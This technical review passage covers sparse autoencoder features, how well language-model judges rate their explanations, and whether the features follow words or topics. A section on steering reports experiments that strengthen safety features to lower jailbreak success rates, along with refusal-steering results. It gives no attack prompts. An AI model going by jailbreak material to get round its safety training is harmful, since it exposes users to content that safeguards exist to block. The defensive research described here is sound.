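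Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether topic models with better word lists group documents better. They fitted 20 LDA models, with 20 to 400 topics, to each text collection and measured how closely each model's document groups matched human-assigned categories. On Wikipedia articles, ChatGPT's ratings of the words had a correlation of −0.38 with this match for broad categories and 0.03 for specific ones. They then had ChatGPT label each topic's ten most probable documents separately and measured how often the labels agreed, which they called purity. Purity had a correlation of 0.72 with the match for both kinds of category. On summaries of legislative bills, word ratings and purity both had correlations of about 0.6.

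Purity would be a good test for language-model features because it distinguishes passages that share a subject from passages that only share a word. A judge that labelled the five "again" spans one at a time might call them nature, school, business, construction and marketing, which gives a low purity. It would mostly label passages on pruning, soil and perennials "gardening", which gives a high purity. The judge never sees the passages side by side, so a word that recurs in all of them can't make them look alike. However, a model may use several names for one subject. ChatGPT produced about ten times as many different labels as there were human categories, so a purity score for features would need a step that merges synonyms.

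*S2WTM* (2025) later used GPT-4's ratings and intrusion answers in place of human judgement to compare its topic model with others. In WALM, Yang and colleagues compared keywords instead of using grades.

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a task closer to how people use topics. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a label for it. The annotator then rates from 1 to 5 how well seven more documents fit the label, and ranks them by how representative they are. One of these seven is always a control that the topic model scores as almost unrelated to the topic. A topic is judged better the more closely the annotator's ratings and rankings match the topic model's estimates.

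At least four people judged each of 48 topics, and the best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This standard was easier to meet for topics from legislative bills than for Wikipedia topics, because people agreed less about the bills. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings agreed at 0.31 to 0.37 for bills and 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia. When people disagree as much as they did about the bills, a model can resemble one of them without being reliable. The models tested included the version of GPT-4o-mini that Wu and colleagues used, so they could have asked their judge to write a label from some of a feature's activating passages and then rate new passages, including one where the feature is inactive.

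Topics whose wording changes are a harder test. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) studied topic models that follow a subject over time, such as digital technology as its vocabulary moved from "desktop" and "software" to "smartphone" and "app". GPT-5.5 read a topic's words from different years, described the themes and rated how similar they were, with instructions not to penalise new vocabulary if the subject stayed the same. Three people also rated the similarity of the themes.

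Across 120 topics, the language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.56 for topics whose vocabulary changed least and 0.29 for those whose vocabulary changed most. With only about 40 topics in each group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the language model is least reliable on the topics where the words themselves are the least useful guide. Agreement also depended on which topic model had produced the word lists. For one topic model, the correlations on three text collections were between 0.50 and 0.72, and for the other they were 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19. Validating a judge on one method's output therefore doesn't validate it for another's, especially when the outputs are as different as word lists and spans.

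### Agreement with reference explanations

Another approach compares a new explanation with an existing one. In *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August 2026, Weihan Meng and colleagues train a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone. They add the direction to the model's internal activity while it reads a fixed prompt, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". A judge, Qwen3-30B, then decides whether the answer agrees with the feature's explanation on Neuronpedia. Reference Agreement is the share of features for which the judge decides that the two agree.

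Many Neuronpedia explanations are too poor to serve as references. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one SAE by hand and found no coherent pattern in the passages that most strongly activated 155 of them. The existing explanation was accurate for only 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. They therefore used Qwen3-30B to filter the references before testing. On 1,000 features that passed the strictest filter, the best version of their method reached 56.1% agreement. The same model scored 1.2% before training, so the judge doesn't accept just any answer. These scores apply only to features that already had a good explanation, which are a minority of the dictionary.

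Qwen3-30B both filters the references and judges the answers, so any bias it has toward one style of explanation affects both steps. Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the filtered references by hand and found them generally sound, but they don't report a similar check of the judge's decisions.

The judge's instructions are also much more lenient than the filter's. The filter marks down vague labels, whereas the judge accepts an answer that is broader or narrower than the reference, or that has a strong direct association with it. This leniency can hide the difference between a topic and a word. For example, one published feature's strongest token is always "forever". Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", which describes a topic, while the trained model's is just the word "forever". The judge would probably count the two as agreeing. A method could therefore reach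 a high Reference Agreement while describing every lexical feature as a topic, or every topic as a word.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge the broader limit that agreement "does not establish the absolute correctness of generated explanations". The references came from activating passages, so an explanation that repeats a reference's mistake counts as a success, and one that corrects it may count as a failure.

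## Whether the feature itself follows a topic

If the feature that activates most strongly on "forever" responds only to that word, the one-word explanation is right and Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states" is wrong. If the feature also responds to other ways of saying that something lasts, Neuronpedia's explanation is better. Comparing the two explanations can't show which words the feature responds to.

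This is also the main objection to diversity scores. For a feature that is active only on "CSV", the explanation "CSV; CSV; CSV; CSV; csv" is accurate, but a diversity score would rank it below a list of ten different words, at least nine of which would be wrong.

### Four combinations of feature and explanation

A feature can be lexical or topical, and so can its explanation, which makes four combinations. The table illustrates these with a feature for the word "border" and a feature for gardening.

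| Feature responds to | Explanation | Result | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "border" | "the word 'border'" | Correct | No error, despite low diversity |
| The word "border" | "gardening" | Too broad | Gardening passages without "border" |
| Gardening | "the word 'border'" | Too narrow | Active passages without "border" |
| Gardening | "gardening" | Correct | No error |

The detection test can catch the narrow explanation if it includes weakly activating passages. It can miss the broad one because some words rarely occur outside their subject. A feature for the word "basidia" would be active only in passages about fungi, so the label "fungi" would fit all of them. Random inactive passages would seldom be about fungi, so the label could get a perfect score unless the test included passages about fungi that lack the word.

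Diversity scores would make more sense if researchers compared the diversity of an explanation with that of the feature's activity. The "CSV" explanation matches a feature that is active on only one token, because both have an effective number of one. Ten equally weighted words would not match that feature, nor would five copies of "border" match a feature that is active on forty different gardening words.

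### Token distribution entropy

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. They added up the feature's activation on each token across the passages that activate it most strongly, turned the totals into shares, and calculated the entropy of those shares. The entropy is zero for a feature active only on "Security" and 2 bits for one that divides its activation equally among "prune", "soil", "bulbs" and "hybrid".

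They wanted to know whether common scores for SAEs can distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output
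- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the input vector with fresh random noise each time a token occurs

Heap and colleagues then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

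A model with random weights has not learned what any text is about. But the same token always enters it as the same vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find it. The resulting features are easy to explain because each one follows a single token. Fuzzing correctly gives these explanations high scores, so a high average score can't show that a dictionary contains features that follow topics.

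The entropy did differ between the versions. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. It was consistently high in the noise control, where tokens have no stable vectors and features are active on an arbitrary mixture of them, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature follows a topic.

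Entropy and fuzzing scores are more informative together. In the randomised models, features with higher entropy had worse explanations. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Looking for this combination is a good way to find candidates for topical features, although a feature for pronouns would have it too.

The published examples include lexical features whose explanations are too broad and make them seem more topical than they are. In a fully randomised model, one feature is active on "Christian" in all three printed passages. Two are about Hans Christian Andersen and one is about Christian leaders, but the explanation describes nouns "often related to religion or technology". Another feature, from a model that kept its trained embeddings, is active on "tasks" in all three passages. According to its explanation,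 the tasks often have a professional or organisational context, but one passage is about mitochondria.

### Limits of the entropy measure

Entropy can make a lexical feature look topical, or the reverse. A feature that is equally active on four spellings of "csv" has the same 2 bits as the gardening feature above, so researchers should merge word families before calculating entropy. A feature that is active on "border" only in gardening articles has an entropy of zero, even though it depends on the subject. Because Heap and colleagues used only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, a topical feature with near-identical top passages would look lexical, just as it would with TopAct.

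Entropy doesn't keep rising with depth in every model either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues measured it in every layer of Gemma 3 4B, along with the share of each feature's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. Features depended least on particular tokens in the middle layers. Those in late layers may depend on them more because late layers prepare the model's prediction of the next token. Wu and colleagues explained features from layer 8 of 32, so their dictionary may contain more lexical features than one from the middle of the model would.

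Checking whether the different tokens are related would also be useful. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) does this for a model of patient records, in which each token belongs to a category such as laboratory tests or medication. In the first layer, 45.7% of features were active on a single type of token. At layer 6, features were active on an average of 29.9 types, but 92.2% had more than half of their activations in one category. These categories are much broader than most topics, but the same calculation would work with narrower ones.

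### Features that a single token can activate

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) tested features by giving the model one token at a time, preceded only by the marker that starts a text. In a public SAE for layer 8 of the small model GPT-2, 76% of the features could be activated by at least one token alone. This is an upper limit on the share of lexical features, because a topic feature for gardening might also be active on the word "gardening" by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

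They attribute this to two properties of the training data. The model's activity at a token is often close to its activity when that token appears alone, even in later layers, and some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its total error by learning the most common tokens, and they found that its error was lower on more frequent tokens.

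Their remedy is to give the SAE the token for free. They add a table with one learned vector $\mathbf{t}_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, so that the rebuilt activity becomes

$$\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{t}_w + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The features then only have to account for what the token alone does not predict. In all the SAEs trained this way, single tokens strongly activated fewer than 5% of the features. The public SAE differs from these in other ways, so the fall from 76% is not entirely due to the table.

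Removing single-token features does not necessarily produce features that follow topics. When Dooms and Wilhelm sorted the first 25 features of one of the new SAEs, only one followed an overall theme, film storylines. Three more responded to short phrases with a common theme, such as birth and death. Most of the others followed word pairs, parts of words or punctuation. A blind comparison of 20 features per SAE rated complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, but often because the features followed longer phrases.

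*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests the effect of frequency more cleanly, using artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, the best of four types of SAE recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%. For that type at least, the obstacle was rarity, which would affect rare words as well as rare topics.

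### Why sparsity can favour a cue word

Ma, Liang and colleagues describe another mechanism that would work regardless of frequency. If a kind of passage always contains the same cue, such as "wait", but expresses its meaning in many ways, the cue adds to the model's activity in one fixed direction, while the meaning is spread over many. An SAE that penalizes the sum of its activations subtracts a fixed amount from each activation and sets any that would fall below zero to zero.

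Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 in a single direction, and the meaning has the same total strength spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. The meaning then has a strength of only 0.1 in each direction, because $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. If the penalty subtracts 0.15 from each, the cue keeps 0.85 and the meaning disappears.

This happens even if the dictionary contains all the right directions, but the result depends on assuming that the meaning is spread out. If a topic added to the model's activity in one steady direction, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The derivation explains how an SAE could miss a topic but doesn't show that it misses most of them.

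Ma, Liang and colleagues looked for features that follow reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into unrelated text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features at least slightly, depending on the combination. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

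A topical feature could also fail this test, since inserting "perennial" into an article about tax might well activate a gardening feature. The test shows that a word is enough to activate the feature, but not that other wordings fail to activate it. Ma, Liang and colleagues therefore examined 248 of the remaining features more closely. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate each feature, and reworded reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

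That standard is very strict. Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind, and a search that thorough would probably find three for almost any feature. The share of rewordings that failed to activate each feature would be more informative than knowing that some failed. Reasoning is also harder to capture than a subject like gardening, so the result doesn't carry over directly to topics.

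### Rewarding steady activation

Bhalla and colleagues changed what the SAE learns, on the grounds that a subject usually lasts for many tokens while grammar changes from word to word. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level content. These features must rebuild the model's activity as well as they can on their own, and the remaining 80% fill in what is missing. An extra term in the training objective rewards the high-level features for staying similar from one token to the next:

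$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t,\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t,\mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1})\big)} .$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t$ is the list of high-level activations at token $t$ of example $i$, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $N$ is the number of examples processed together. A second term of the same form makes the comparison in the other direction.

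The denominator prevents the SAE from satisfying the objective with features that never change. With two examples from different texts, if all the lists of activations are identical, each similarity is 1, the fraction is 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If neighbouring tokens have a similarity of 1 and tokens from different texts have a similarity of 0, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The high-level features therefore have to stay steady within a text and differ between texts.

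Bhalla and colleagues tested what the features represent by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the activations. The text came from exam questions, and the labels were the exam's subject, the question each token came from (its context) and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better than two standard types of SAE on subject and context, with little or no loss on part of speech. The training objective partly explains the context result, since it rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens, which nearly always come from the same question. The subject result is stronger evidence that the features follow topics, because training never paired different questions on the same subject.

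Results from other versions of the method show how much its design matters. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with probes that used five features.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty on change between tokens instead of the comparison across texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Half of the features high-level instead of 20% | +2 | +9 | −8 |
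| Comparison with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |

The same model can therefore appear more grammatical or more contextual depending on how the SAE is trained. Standard label scores barely reflect this difference. On Gemma 2 2B, all three types of SAE averaged 0.83 for explanation accuracy.

Steady activation doesn't prove that a feature follows a topic, though. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features stayed active after the subject changed. The researchers suggest that the model may retain information about the earlier text, in which case these features reflect that retained information as well as the subject of the current passage.

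### Training on whole passages

In a September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues averaged the model's activity over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained three kinds of SAE on the averages. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both. For comparison, they trained a Temporal SAE and a standard token-level SAE called BatchTopK on the same text and layer, with the same dictionary size and average number of active features.

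Averaging weakens whatever changes from token to token. Suppose the subject contributes a component of strength 1 at each of 128 tokens, and each token adds a component of strength 3 in an unrelated direction. In the average, the subject still has a strength of 1, but the rest shrinks to about $3/\sqrt{128}\approx 0.27$. Words that recur throughout the chunk don't cancel out like this, so Mean-Chunk can still learn lexical features. Cross-Chunk's training encourages this less, because details of wording help only if they also predict the neighbouring passage.

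Wang and colleagues then randomly sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary. A language model judged each feature from ten passages that strongly activated it, without being told which SAE the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a concept or function and no rule about surface form, such as a fixed phrase or a name, was enough to explain the pattern.

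34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. With 1,000 features each, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Temporal SAE did no better than BatchTopK, with 16.8% passing, despite its advantage in Bhalla and colleagues' probing experiments. This may be partly because only a fifth of its features are trained to be steady.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the token-level SAEs. The judge did not see activation values, so it couldn't tell where in a passage a feature had been active. That makes a feature that responds to a concept in one sentence harder to recognise than one that describes the whole passage. A feature that fails the test isn't necessarily lexical, because the judge also failed features whose passages had nothing in common.

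### Retrieval and reasoning without the usual words

Two further experiments removed most of the help from shared words. The retrieval test used the SAE's activations for one passage to find another passage from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages could share at most a tenth of their combined distinct words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level method, and 0.7% for random guessing.

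Even with the limit on shared words, two passages with 60 different words each could have ten in common, and a single rare name might be enough to connect them. Cross-Chunk also had an advantage, because predicting a neighbouring passage is close to what it was trained to do. The 64.1% is at least as interesting as the gap, because it suggests that all the token-level features together carry a good deal of information about the subject, whatever each one responds to separately.

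The reasoning test covered five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, a change of plan often marked by "wait". For each kind, Wang and colleagues chose one feature per SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of background documents would pass. They then tested each feature on 100 new passages and two rewritten versions of each passage. One version removed the cue words but kept the reasoning, and the other did the reverse.

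Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages. The features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%, no better than their rate on unrelated text. The Temporal SAE had detected the most on the original passages, averaged over all five kinds of reasoning, so its features were good at finding reasoning only when the cue words were present.

The rewriting put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. It removed the words that had activated their features from one version and kept them in the other, but it did not target the words that mattered most to Mean-Chunk. Wang and colleagues defend this as realistic because people searching for examples of reasoning want to find those without obvious cues. A fairer comparison would remove the words that most strongly activate each method's features.

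The average over all five kinds of reasoning is also less striking than the result for backtracking. Wang and colleagues score each detector by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detects and the share of cue-only passages it rejects, so a detector that never responded would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. The chunk-level features do better than the token-level ones but are far from following reasoning reliably.

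### Missing topics or truly lexical features

Bhalla and colleagues think that the shortage of topical features is probably due to SAEs, and that language models represent meaning in depth. The experiments largely support them. An SAE's activations are calculated only from the model's activity, so any information about the subject that a probe finds in the features must have been in that activity. Wang and colleagues also doubled the share of high-level features by changing the SAE while keeping the model, layer and text the same, which would not have been possible if the model represented only words.

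The repetitive explanations may still be accurate. The work on GPT-2 and the tests with inserted tokens both suggest that many features in ordinary SAEs are lexical. A dictionary can contain a feature for the word "border" with an accurate one-word explanation and still have no feature for gardening. In that case, a more varied explanation of the "border" feature would hide the lack of a gardening feature.

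This limits what better explanations can achieve. If the dictionary of Wu and colleagues had the same share of high-level features as BatchTopK, about 11,000 of its 65,536 features could be given explanations that are too narrow. For many of the other 54,000, the method would be more likely to err by listing varied words. The real share could be quite different, because Wu and colleagues used a different model, an earlier layer and fewer active features per token.

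As in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, information about a topic can also be spread over several features. Features for "prune", "soil" and "perennial" might each respond only to that word, yet together identify a gardening passage very well. This would explain how token-level SAEs do so well at retrieval although few of their features pass the high-level test. The right explanation for each feature would then be a word, even though the features represent the topic as a group.

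## Whether topical explanations are more useful

Wu and colleagues wanted explanations that name topics because they expected such explanations to be better for steering. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. If topical explanations help people choose features, strengthening the chosen features should make a model harder to jailbreak.

### Choosing safety features by their explanations

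The test used Mistral-7B-Instruct and the SAE at layer 8. GPT-4o-mini read the features' explanations and picked out those that matched one of seven kinds of safety strategy. With the word lists, it chose the 141 features mentioned at the start. The steering method then changed the model's activity at every token to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \beta\,\bar{\mathbf{d}} ,$$

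where $S$ is the set of chosen features and $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ is the average of their directions. The sum removes whatever activity the features already have, and the last term adds a fixed amount of their average direction. Wu and colleagues tried several values of the strength $\beta$ and settled on 2.5.

The table gives the jailbreak success rate and, where Wu and colleagues report it, a helpfulness score for ordinary requests. Self-Reminder uses no steering, only a prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly.

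| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 6.5 |
| Features chosen from TopAct | 83.0 | – |
| Features chosen from N2G | 80.6 | – |
| Features chosen from word lists | 73.2 | 6.0 |
| Word lists, layer 16 | 83.6 | – |
| Word lists, layer 24 | 82.6 | – |
| Self-Reminder | 73.0 | 6.3 |

Only the word lists at layer 8 led to a clear improvement. Wu and colleagues used a random 10% of the benchmark, and all their rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 prompts. The difference between N2G and the word lists would then have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 7.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But Wu and colleagues don't mention using separate prompts to choose $\beta$, and choosing it on the test prompts would exaggerate the gain. They also tried other strengths with the TopAct and N2G features but found no clear improvement.

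Wu and colleagues blame the failure of those features on explanations that are too lexical. One feature chosen from N2G has the raw explanation "locks; locks; lock; have a two-stage lock; lock" and the summary "Locking mechanisms or security systems". GPT-4o-mini classified it as physical defence. A feature chosen from the word lists in the same category has the explanation "contact, phone, unit, accuracy, exact, burning, location, precise, details, smoke", summarised as emergency response and location tracking. Strengthening a feature for the word "lock" would understandably not make a model refuse a dangerous request, but it is less clear why strengthening one for emergency calls would. They did not steer with either feature alone, so the example shows how the selections differed but not why one worked better.

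The word lists also provided far more explained features to choose from. The most useful safety features may have been among those that TopAct and N2G could not explain. Choosing only from features that all three methods had explained would remove this difference.

The results at layers 16 and 24 are a reason not to generalise. Wu and colleagues suggest that steering so late leaves the model too few layers in which to adjust its answer. They also kept their other settings the same, including $\beta$, which may have had a weaker effect at these layers because internal activity usually grows with depth. Even compared with steering at layer 8, the reminder prompt prevented as many attacks and reduced helpfulness less.

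Wu and colleagues found that erasing the activity of 48 features that GPT-4o-mini had labelled harmful had almost no effect, lowering the attack rate only to 81.0%. They conclude that keeping a model aware of safety matters more than making it forget harmful content. Another possibility is that the word lists were a poor guide to which features respond to harmful requests, since the words come from the model's output vectors and not from text that activated the features.

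### Describing a feature by its effect

That origin also matters for the main result because steering changes what a model writes, so output words could be the better guide to its effects even if they named no topic.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues for describing both what a feature responds to and what it makes the model write. One feature in the paper is active on sentences about business competition, and strengthening it pushes the model toward the idea of war. Neither fact alone explains the feature, which seems to represent things like trade wars and bidding wars.

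They compared descriptions written from activating texts with two kinds based on output. One used vocabulary projection. The other strengthened the feature on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens became more or less likely. Each description then faced two tests:

- For the input, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
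- For the output, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written with the feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened, and had to pick the set that fitted the description.

Descriptions from activating texts usually did best on the input test but worse on the output test. On the output test for SAEs on the main internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with descriptions from activating texts, 56.5% with vocabulary projection and 54.9% with token changes. Guessing would give 33.3%. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

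Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, choosing features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of pairs, covered different aspects that made sense together in 23%, and had no clear relation in 13%. In the remaining 23%, the description from vocabulary projection was broader. For features like these, a word list can look more topical than a set of spans even though both are accurate, because the feature's effect is broader than its trigger, so frequency bias isn't needed to explain the difference.

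Word lists may also help in studying some features that seem inactive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested features that Neuronpedia listed as never active, using prompts built from the features' output words. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main activity, but only 9% of those from one of its components. Most of the activated features needed just one word after the marker that opens a text, so this is evidence that the features work but not that they follow topics.

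### One repeated word can be enough

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on input and output. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among its top 20 words by vocabulary projection. For the output score, they strengthened the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to write one of those 20 words. Few features in Gemma 2 scored highly on both.

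Two of their examples show how little word diversity has to do with steering. One feature's top five words are all spellings of "primary", and the other's are all forms of "hair", so a diversity score would rate the two lists as equally poor. Strengthening the "primary" feature, which has an output score near zero, first had no relevant effect and then made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

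Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features on *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark on which simple baselines had beaten SAEs. A judge model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average overall score from 0.293 to 0.546. At layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The benchmark's published scores at layer 20 were 0.191 for SAEs, 0.602 for LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) and 1.075 for asking the model to mention the concept.

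The paper's main reported improvement, two to three times, compares the filtered features with the published SAE scores. The gains over the paper's own unfiltered features are 1.9 and 1.2 times. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail, so the averages cover different sets of concepts.

In these models, features in the first half of the layers had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mistral, where steering worked a quarter of the way through the layers and failed later. They steered with 141 features at once and measured refusals instead of particular words, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But together they make it doubtful that any one layer is best for steering.

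### Interpretability scores and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relationship between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. For each tested feature, a judge model wrote a description and used it in a detection test with 14 passages. Each SAE's interpretability score was the judge's average accuracy over 100 features, and its steering score was measured with the method from *AxBench*.

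The rank agreement between the two scores, measured by Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agreement was strongest in SAEs with about 50 active features per token, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with 520 or more.

This weakly supports choosing an SAE by its interpretability score. It doesn't test whether topical explanations are more useful, because accurate explanations of lexical features count just as much toward that score. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show which features within one SAE are best for steering.

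To choose features, Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a measure that needs no explanation. They strengthen a feature on a short neutral prompt and compare the model's confidence in its most likely next token before and after:

$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{after}} + \ln p_{\text{before}} .$$

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is about −1.1. Features with large changes in either direction become candidates, and the method keeps whichever group of candidates steers best.

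| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average 30%. The 52.52% figure may be an average over individual SAEs. Keeping the group that steers best also favours groups that did well by luck.

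They report that the link with interpretability disappears after this selection, with a $\tau_b$ of −0.069. However, that figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the final steering score. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, and one whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 gains 150%, although the first steers better before and after selection. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features.

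Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, also chose features without using explanations, and had a similar target to Wu and colleagues. They took features that were more active on prompts from the same safety benchmark than on neutral text, and that affected the model's output. They then found the smallest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 73 of 75 features produced this increase on their own. They did not measure side effects, so a feature that made the model refuse everything would count as a success.

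Features whose directions had close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 at that layer and weaker in most other settings. This is probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones. Redundant features, which lower a dictionary's distinctness, may therefore be easier to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and suggests adding related features that split one concept between them.

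### Features matched to whole subjects

The best evidence that topical coverage helps with steering comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A feature counted as detecting a post if it was active on more than a set share of the post's tokens, which was never below 5%. In a 400-token post, even the lowest threshold required activity on more than 20 tokens. A feature for the single word "baseball" would seldom reach that, so the rule favours features that stay active throughout text on a subject.

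They matched features to tags by a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. If $t$ is the share of tagged posts that the feature detects and $f$ is the share of other posts it detects by mistake, their setting gives

$$F = \frac{2t}{2t + 999f + (1-t)} .$$

A feature that flags 60% of baseball posts and 0.1% of other posts scores 0.46, while one that flags 90% of baseball posts and 1% of other posts scores 0.15. The score therefore penalizes false alarms much more than missed posts. This suits these tags because users often don't tag subjects that a post mentions only briefly.

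With the 50 best matches and a filter based on the output score, steering on several forums came close to the published result for LoRA but remained below prompting. Removing the filter made a modest difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement did not come only from clearer labels. This contrasts with Arad and colleagues' view that input activations reveal little about steering, perhaps because their input score checks individual tokens, while Jørgensen and Hansen measure activity across a whole post.

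The approach has so far worked only for some popular subjects in one model. Jørgensen and Hansen required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so simple tags such as "alcohol" were probably easier concepts to begin with.

Their examples also show that a feature's close match with a subject doesn't guarantee a topical effect. When the "alcohol" feature was strengthened, the model translated "good evening" into French and added advice to drink responsibly. With the "training" feature strengthened, it drew a house out of repetitions of the word "hypertrophy". With the "equipment" feature strengthened, it answered a question about greener holidays with advice on shoes.

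### Exploring collections of text

People who explore a collection of documents care more about what a feature responds to than about its effect on the output. SAE-TM merges features into topics for this purpose, but Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep them separate in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record every feature's highest activation, giving 65,536 numbers per document. Comparing how often each feature is active in two collections shows how the collections differ.

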